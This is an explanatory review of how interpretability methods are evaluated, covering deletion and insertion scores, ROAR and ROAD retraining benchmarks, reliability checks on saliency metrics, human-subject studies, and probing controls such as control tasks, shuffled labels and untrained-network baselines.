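*RISE* (2018), a paper on a saliency method of the same name, proposed two scores for attribution maps, deletion and insertion. It argued for automatic scoring on the grounds that people can't tell whether a map shows the true cause of a network's decision. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels from most to least important according to the map, records the network's confidence in its chosen class after each step, and measures the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means confidence collapsed early. For the insertion score, one adds pixels to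 an empty image in the same order, and a large area is good. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapted both scores to detectors by measuring how similar the output stays to the original detection.

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D. One map ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, B, A. The network's confidence might fall like this:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
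|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| D first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.725 |

The first map has the better deletion score. Its insertion score is 0.725, because an image with only A inserted is the same as one with B, C and D deleted. In general, if both tests replace missing pixels with the same filler, insertion is equivalent to deleting the least important pixels first.

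Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with something else, such as black, the average colour or noise, and the result looks unlike anything the network saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so over four fifths of the drop came from showing the original network unfamiliar images. A deletion curve can't separate this effect from the loss of important pixels.

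*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion begins at the real image, while insertion begins at a black one. It also found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper says this helps explain why its method leads on deletion while RISE leads on insertion.

### Are the scores consistent?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) used methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, to check whether scores are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results. A score must be reliable to be valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to. They couldn't establish validity because they had no true maps to compare against.

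They used one network, with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. One of the scores was the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_(k=1..L) [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the network's confidence after k removals, and the result is averaged over images. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF), and a low one is good when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). The other score, faithfulness, is the correlation between each pixel's claimed relevance and the change in confidence when pixels are changed one at a time.

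The first check measures how consistently a score ranks the saliency methods from one image to the next. Krippendorff's α expresses this consistency as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was similar on most images. A low α is weaker evidence against a score than a poor result on the other two checks, because SHAP might really be better on frogs and worse on trucks, and even a perfect score would then rank the methods differently across images.

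A second check measured how strongly the scores of different saliency methods correlate across images. The average correlations ranged from 0.13, for faithfulness, to 0.67.

The third check compared the scores with each other and found poor agreement. The correlation between faithfulness and MoRF was at most 0.34 for any saliency method, and 0.00 for SHAP. MoRF and LeRF had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP, but a good map should have a high MoRF value and a low LeRF value, so the images on which SHAP did well by one score tended to be those on which it did badly by the other. This is probably because the network's confidence drops more easily on some images than on others, whichever pixels are perturbed first. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the scores were not, in general, measuring the same quantity.

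Small choices also changed the rankings. Under MoRF, gradient × input came first when the average colour replaced each removed pixel, and SHAP came first when random colours did. LeRF gave nearly the opposite ranking, with the edge detector first, although it doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low relevance to large blocks of even colour, and painting those blocks with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. They present these results as an illustration from one network and one dataset, not as a general conclusion about the scores.

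### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues tried to eliminate the problem of unfamiliar images with a benchmark called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further versions at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times over, and measure their accuracy on test images with the same kind of damage.

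The better the map, the further accuracy should fall when the features it ranks highest are removed. In a toy problem with 4 informative features out of 16, removing features in the worst possible order still made accuracy drop quickly when the model was not retrained, as if the order were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

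The benchmark includes two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel edge filter. They set a floor that any useful method should beat. These are the accuracies after removal of 90% of the pixels, where lower is better:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edges | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
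| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse still on Food 101, where removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the controls by a wide margin. Like SmoothGrad, both use noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging and VarGrad takes the variance. The table shows both applied to the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues' full results show Guided Backprop slightly ahead of random at 10% removal on all three datasets, although they say that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level.

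Part of the failure occurs because the benchmark ranks pixels by signed value, which puts pixels with strongly negative attributions last even though the network may depend on them heavily. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, so that pixels were ranked by magnitude, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the random control left scattered pixels from which a network can guess the missing ones. Removing a solid block probably destroys more information wherever it falls, so random blocks would have been a fairer control for these two methods.

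### What the mask gives away

Retraining fixes one problem but creates another, because the new network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this extra cue, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out its consequences in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their example, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the correct side. The retrained network can use the hole to classify the image, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a low score.

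They express this in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the benchmark should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to recover from the filled image. If every removed pixel is filled with the same distinctive colour, the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask affects the score.

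The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw complete images.

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. They solve for all the missing pixels at once, because neighbours may be missing too, and then add a little noise. The rankings of eight methods under MoRF and LeRF had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filler. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 under MoRF and 0.94 under LeRF. Their benchmark, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), therefore skips retraining and takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

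This undermines ROAR's results for particular methods. A random mask contains no class information, so the leak doesn't raise the random control's accuracy, but it can raise accuracy for the real methods and make them look worse than random. Among the variants of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad came last under MoRF with the fixed colour. With the new filler it came first, and the squared and variance versions, which had ranked far ahead in ROAR, came third and fourth.

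The agreement between MoRF and LeRF suggests that Rong and colleagues removed a real source of error, but both rankings could still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD share a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. It also lists eleven papers that used ROAR to benchmark attribution methods, the most recent from 2025.

### Damaging the explanation on purpose

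Hedström and colleagues call their framework of minor and disruptive perturbations MetaQuantus. They motivate it with an example in which one faithfulness metric ranked the plain gradient first of three methods and another ranked it last. A metric could pass both parts of their test while measuring the wrong thing. For example, a measure of a map's blurriness might change little under slight noise and sharply when the weights are random.

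Selbæk and Hammer get closer to validity by damaging the explanation itself. Their metric rebuilds a model's predictions from an explanation's curves, and the fall in SHAP's score when they shuffled those curves was one result of a larger experiment with four kinds of model, 20 data splits and four explanation methods. Besides SHAP and LIME, these were partial dependence, which plots the average prediction if every case had a given feature value, and accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up small changes within narrow ranges of a feature. They damaged the curves in three ways:

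- Permutation shuffles the values along each curve. If the effects at ages 20, 40, 60 and 80 are −2, −1, 1 and 2, a shuffle might give 1, −2, 2 and −1.
- Amplitude-matched noise replaces the values with random ones that have the same standard deviation as the original curve.
- Graded noise is added to the intact curve, with a standard deviation from 0.1 to 4 times the curve's own.

The scores below are R² against the model's predictions, with no refitting, because rescaling the curves could partly repair the damage:

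| Method | Intact | Permuted | Amplitude-matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

Under graded noise, all four scores crossed zero when the noise was between one and two times the curve's own amplitude.

The size of the collapse is not a measure of quality. If a ruined predictor g has the right average but is unrelated to the model's output f, its expected squared error is Var(f) + Var(g), which gives

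R² = 1 − [Var(f) + Var(g)] / Var(f) = −Var(g) / Var(f)

A method with flatter curves therefore scores closer to zero. LIME falls the least because its fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients, as Selbæk and Hammer point out, not because its explanations are more robust to damage.

They then gave the same damaged explanations to five established metrics. The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, where chance is 0.5 and the noise is in multiples of the curve's amplitude:

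| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity compares an explanation with the model's response to small input changes. It detected heavy noise almost every time, so it would have passed a benchmark that used only noise, but surprisingly it usually scored the permuted explanation better than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer argue that this happens because infidelity mostly tests the size of attributions, which permutation preserves.

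Max-sensitivity's good result also needs caution, because the metric measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for every input would get a perfect score. Max-sensitivity probably did well here because the damage made the curves jagged. Selbæk and Hammer also concede that a test that damages curves may suit their own curve-based metric, and that this metric was not better than faithfulness correlation (p = 0.371). These results are not evidence for the faithfulness score that Tomsett and colleagues tested, because that score changes single pixels in images, while faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features, here in tabular data.

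An easier precaution is to publish the score of a worthless explanation next to the real one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) does this for a score that ranks features by attribution and by how much a small shift in each one changes the prediction, then correlates the two rankings. On California house prices, SHAP scored 0.626 and LIME scored 0.711. On wine quality, SHAP scored 0.290 and LIME scored 0.313. Random attributions scored about 0.00.

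LIME scored higher than SHAP on both datasets, although it was clearly the worst of the four methods in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison. The two metrics measure different things. LIME fits a straight line around each case, and shifting a feature slightly tests that local slope. SHAP reports a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, and that contribution can be near zero even where the slope is steep. Two metrics whose scores both change when explanations are ruined can therefore still rank intact explanations differently.

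### Do better scores help people?

Many explanations are meant for people, and two studies from 2026 tested whether these scores predict how people respond to them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, that differ in how they represent a missing feature. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the help of a model's score and one of the explanations, or with no explanation. They also rated their own confidence and the explanation's clarity.

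The variants with the best deletion score and the best insertion score were both among the three that participants found confusing. The variant they rated clearest had one of the lowest insertion scores. After controlling for case difficulty and reviewer experience, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no positive association between the standard scores and either clarity or confidence. Three variants raised confidence substantially, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6 relative to no explanation, but none reliably improved decision accuracy. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Clarity is also different from understanding, and a faithful account of a convoluted model may well be confusing.

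Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested understanding more directly. They showed 200 people wiggly curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would assign each curve to class A or class B. The class depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. For each participant, the highlight overlapped that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it:

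| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 |
| 85% | 0.625 |
| 70% | 0.544 |
| 55% | 0.525 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Participants were significantly less accurate when highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, with no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Even with perfect highlights, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the rule. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether a poor highlight is worse than none. It measured correctness as overlap with a known region because no one can set a deletion score to an exact level.

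Earlier studies reviewed by Baer and colleagues found no clear link between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model, but those studies compared methods whose maps also differed in appearance and complexity. The new experiment changed only the position of the highlight, so it is better evidence that large errors hurt understanding. It doesn't settle whether small errors do, because the difference between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive. Competing explanation methods could plausibly differ by about that much.

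## Probe accuracy with random labels and untrained networks

Probes are easier to score than attribution maps because they predict labels that people have already assigned, such as each word's part of speech. But it is hard to tell how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network, because the probe also learns from its training examples. If the activations merely identify each word, a large enough probe can still learn that "dog" is a noun. Researchers check for this by training the probe on random labels or on activations from an untrained network.

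### One random tag for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, which gives each distinct word a fixed random tag. For example, if "the" is randomly tagged as a verb, "dog" as a preposition and "ran" as an adjective, they keep those tags in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

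A probe that memorizes a random tag for each word type can still label new sentences accurately, because most of their words also appeared in training. Its highest possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose type appeared in training, plus the share it guesses correctly. If 95% of test tokens have types seen in training and 10% of guesses on the rest are correct, the maximum is 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 95.5%.

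A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang used 45 part-of-speech tags and probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer, got 97.3% and 92.8% right, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP could have gotten most of its accuracy by memorizing words.

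They ran the same comparison on dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control task, each word type always attaches either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
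| | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

One of the MLPs learned the random attachments better than the real grammar. (The paper's text credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7 at these settings, but its table gives that figure for a version with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training.)

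Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, hardly helped. With dropout, the selectivity of the one-layer MLP on parts of speech fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. This is probably the most useful practical result in the paper, because it means the usual probes were far larger than the task required.

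Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang probed both ELMo layers and a baseline that passes ELMo's word embeddings (vectors that represent each word without its context) through a recurrent layer with random weights. These are the part-of-speech results:

| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
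| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Selectivity suggests, as accuracy alone does not, that ELMo's second layer encodes something about parts of speech beyond the words themselves. The linear probe is less accurate on this layer than on the first and no more accurate than on the untrained layer, but its selectivity is the highest of the three. Its accuracy on the random tags, which is its accuracy on the real tags minus selectivity, falls from 75.7% on the untrained layer to 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Word identity is therefore harder to read from the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe with 96.6% accuracy there must be relying on something else. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the control task measures how well the probe could memorize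 words, not what it relied on in the real task.

### Is memorizing a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property from a representation and learning the task. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the tag, R is the activation vector, H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so a probe with lower loss gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

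They also objected to how control tasks work. A control task gives a word the same tag every time, which removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult, such as "love" being sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task as well as anything can, by returning the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity also favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language.

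They accept an awkward consequence of their own position. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. That amount is known before anyone trains a probe, and it would be the same for an untrained network that also gave every sentence different activations.

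Pimentel and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the activations with a "control function" of them, c(R), that keeps only the identity of the word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They compared multilingual BERT, which represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word type one fixed vector. On part-of-speech tags, BERT had a positive estimated gain in only five of 11 languages. The largest was 8.8% of the total uncertainty, in Korean, while the estimate for Turkish was −4.2%. True gains can't be negative, so the negative estimates show how far the trained probes fell short of ideal ones. On dependency labels, BERT had a positive gain in every language, up to 12.2%. Part-of-speech tagging is evidently a poor test of what a language model learns from context, because most words have only one likely tag.

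The disagreement is about what a probe is for. Someone who wants to know whether the information exists should use the best possible probe, but already knows the answer. Most interpretability researchers want to know whether the network has put the information in a form that is easy to use, and that question makes sense only if the probe is limited. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading and point out that "ease of extraction" had no rigorous definition; selectivity is a rough substitute for one.

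### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by swapping the network. They were studying an alternative to probes in which the researcher trains a prefix, a sequence of artificial input vectors, that gets the language model GPT-2 to output the tag itself. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with every parameter reset at random. All the figures are percentages:

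| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Accuracy on random tags was lower with the untrained network for all three methods, so it does not depend only on the probe. For prompting, it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, about what one gets by always choosing the most common tag. Hewitt and Liang's results had already suggested this dependence on more than the probe, since the same linear probe learned between 65% and 76% of the random tags depending on the layer.

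The two tests also rank the methods in opposite orders. Prompting ranks worst on the trained network, where it has the lowest selectivity, but best on the untrained network, because it learns the least on its own. Its accuracy there is barely higher than that of always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP reaches almost 48%. Li and colleagues favour the second measure. The tests probably conflict because the prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, which are good at recognising words, so a trained GPT-2 helps it memorise random tags as well as real ones.

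*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity during a language model's training and illustrates how hard the absolute number is to interpret. It reports negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two properties, the length of a dependency link and its depth in the sentence's structure, because word identity is easier to read than either. In its tasks about n-grams (short sequences of words), the training and test sets share no sequences, so memorized labels are useless on the test set. The control probe's R² is below zero, and subtracting it makes selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. Zero selectivity therefore means different things in different tasks. Changes within a task are easier to interpret, and selectivity for both dependency properties rose steadily during training.

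### Shuffling every label

Barez and colleagues summarize a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. They omit that all tokens of a word type share a label, which is what makes the test informative. If each example got its own random label, as in ordinary label shuffling, a probe would almost certainly score near chance on held-out data.

Suppose the held-out labels are random and class k has probability p_k. A probe that predicts class k with probability q_k is right with probability

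Σ_k q_k · p_k

When labels are random and the K classes are equally common, a probe's expected test accuracy is 1/K whatever it predicts. A large MLP on a trained network and a linear probe on an untrained one both score at chance, because nothing they learn from the training labels applies to the test labels. In a control task, a word like "dog" keeps the same random tag in the training and test sets, so a probe that memorizes well gets a high score.

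*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, runs a shuffle of this kind and calls it a control task. It gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer from A to D, and reports that the probe's selectivity is above 25 points on the layer that produces the answer. Because each question is labeled separately, the training labels don't help predict the test labels, and control accuracy should be about 25% for any probe. Selectivity here is therefore just accuracy minus chance, which doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the result is independent of the choice of probe.

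In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They trained a logistic regression on the activations of a single layer to predict whether five documents answered a question, failed to answer it or contradicted each other. Across 16 models, its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, its accuracy averaged 0.332 (spread 0.013), close to the 1/3 that the formula gives.

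The drop in accuracy after shuffling the labels can't rule out the most obvious shortcut in this dataset, which is detecting near-identical documents. Huq and colleagues built each contradictory set from a document that answers the question and a copy with a different answer, and the other sets had no such pair. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to duplicated text as well as to contradiction, so accuracy would fall to 0.33 whichever one the probe used. Adding sets with two near-identical documents that give the same answer would separate the two explanations. A more useful control in the same paper is a classifier given only word frequencies. It scored 0.356, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result.

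Shuffling can also make nearly everything look significant. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) probed physics-informed neural networks, which take a position and a time as input and learn to output the solution of a differential equation. The probes predicted physical quantities, such as how steep the solution is at each point. When they shuffled each quantity's values across the grid of points, every quantity passed the test, with a real score more than five standard deviations above the shuffled scores. The quantities vary smoothly over space and time, and almost any network with this architecture computes smooth functions of its inputs, so a probe can fit them easily. Shuffling turns a smooth quantity into noise that no probe can fit, so passing the test showed only that the quantity was smooth.

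Shuffled labels can still expose a leak between the training and test sets, such as duplicate examples, and show how much a score varies by chance in a small sample. They can't show whether a probe's accuracy comes from what the network has learned or from something else in the input that correlates with the label.

### Controls that keep the shortcut

Hewitt and Liang's control task works by measuring how well a probe can do using only the identity of the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models as they count characters, argues that control tasks don't suit its probes because its labels are not tied to word types as parts of speech are. That is a good reason not to copy the word-type design, but a probe might still exploit some other regularity in the data, such as word length. The paper also notes that it uses the simplest possible linear probe.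 This defense is weaker than it sounds, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted 71.2% of their random tags correctly.

A study of reasoning shows how to adapt the design. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had language models solve problems step by step and saved the activations at each step. They then inserted each saved activation vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector alone. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random recovering vector above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

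The shortcut here is position, because vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could estimate how far along a vector is and predict the usual success rate for that point, without detecting anything specific to the vector. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around this:

- They gave all the vectors at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can predict these labels only by working out the position. It scored 0.615.
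- They shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, so that each position kept its true success rate. A probe can do well only by using those rates. It scored 0.552.

Both scores are above 0.5, the score ordinary shuffling would have given. The fixed labels show how well a probe can read the position, while the shuffle within positions shows how much the position helps with the real task. The right floor for the probe's 0.836 is therefore 0.552, and the remaining 0.284 is a substantial effect. The same control also shows that the probe for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, failed on a causal reasoning task, where its AUROC of 0.524 was only 0.042 above its floor.

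These controls don't cover every shortcut. Some questions have many more recovering vectors than others, and a probe that could identify those questions would score above both controls. Shuffling the labels among each question's vectors would test for this.

### Comparing with untrained networks

An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat than guessing. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network as from a trained one. The trained network had a clear advantage only when the probe had less training data, which made memorizing harder.

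*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran three probing experiments, each with 100 randomized networks, and used the Monte Carlo test it proposes to rank the trained network among them.

The first experiment used BERT and film reviews from IMDb. A linear probe predicted whether a review was positive or negative from the average activations at each layer, using 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random networks. At the usual 0.05 threshold, this means at least five of the random networks matched or beat each trained layer.

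The experiment shows that beating chance on this task is very weak evidence of anything BERT learned. A random network still responds differently to "wonderful" and "dreadful", and a probe can learn from its own training data which word goes with praise. But the experiment doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained network's lead over the random ones grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant.

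The part-of-speech probes used 500 sentences from a news corpus. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers beat the random networks. They beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always picks the most common tag.

The third experiment repeated part of a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that linear probes can predict a place's location from a language model's activations at the place's name. In this experiment, the probe predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random networks kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, and only the layers above them had random weights.

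The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, because fragments of place names differ from region to region. After the random layers, R² dropped to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network, the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores, which is overwhelming statistical evidence of an improvement, though a modest one. Most of the geographic information that the probe recovered was already in the embeddings, and the trained layers added a little.

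### Random layers carry real information

One could object that these baselines are unfair, because a probe that finds information passed on by random layers has not made a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees, and warns against concluding that the layers that failed its test lack part-of-speech information.

The reply is right about claims that information is present. If a researcher wants to build a sentiment classifier from BERT's activations, it doesn't matter that a random network would have worked almost as well. The baseline matters when the claim is that the network computes or has learned the property, and published probing results often suggest this. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) makes the distinction explicit by calling a property decodable if a linear probe can extract it from a frozen trained model, and reserving "emergence"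 for a stronger claim that takes a random network's score into account.

The accuracy of an untrained baseline depends on which parts of the network stay trained. Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and their linear probe reached 38.84%. The corpora, networks and training procedures also differed, so the embeddings may not explain the whole gap. A paper could call either baseline "an untrained network", but keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers add, while resetting them tests what the whole model learned. The semantic-role study trains the embeddings on the probing task itself and leaves only the layers above them random, which should give a higher baseline accuracy than either.

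Researchers can also choose properties that can't be read directly from the input. Patil and colleagues did this after their shuffling test proved useless. For each equation, they built a set of "null networks" from five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. A probe passed only if its score on the network trained on that equation was above the 95th percentile of scores on the null networks. Including networks trained on other equations makes the test stricter, because a probe can't pass just by detecting structure that any trained network would have. Linear probes passed for 16 of 25 quantities. For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump that flattens out, probes reached an R² of about 1 on every network. The network trained on the heat equation had solved it to within 0.1%, so it failed to beat the others because the target was too easy, not because it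 had learned nothing.

The more convincing result concerns Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which steep fronts form:

u_t + u · u_x = ν · u_xx

Here u is the fluid's velocity, and the subscripts denote its rates of change in time (t) and space (x). The second term on the left describes how the fluid carries itself along (advection), and the term on the right how friction smooths out the velocity (diffusion). A network can solve the equation only if these terms balance, so there is reason to expect a trained network to represent each of them. Patil and colleagues fixed five predictions and the scoring rules in advance, then trained networks on three new equations of this kind. All five predictions held. For Burgers' equation starting from a smooth bump, the probe's R² for the diffusion term was 0.991, compared with 0.149 for the null networks, and for the advection term it was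 0.993, compared with 0.558.

One prediction was a negative control. Any network can easily represent the size of u, so probe accuracy for it should not exceed the null networks' accuracy by the required margin, and it didn't. Patil and colleagues also checked whether the probes were just reworking the network's output. A simple formula using position, time and the output predicted the advection term with an R² of 0.84 but the diffusion term with only 0.36. The diffusion result is therefore much better evidence that the hidden layer contains information beyond the output.

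### Probes that read the wrong variable

A probe can be more accurate than probes trained on random labels or on untrained networks and still find something that the network never uses. Researchers often test for use by deleting the direction that the probe found and checking whether the network's performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this deletes very little of the information. When Jiang removed the direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one (0.988 against 0.987 in one network, and 1.000 both times in another). This can happen when a network stores a value more than once. For example, if h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The test then shows only whether the network's performance depends on the deleted copy.

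Jiang instead kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained networks, this reduced accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked unimportant when Jiang removed only one direction.

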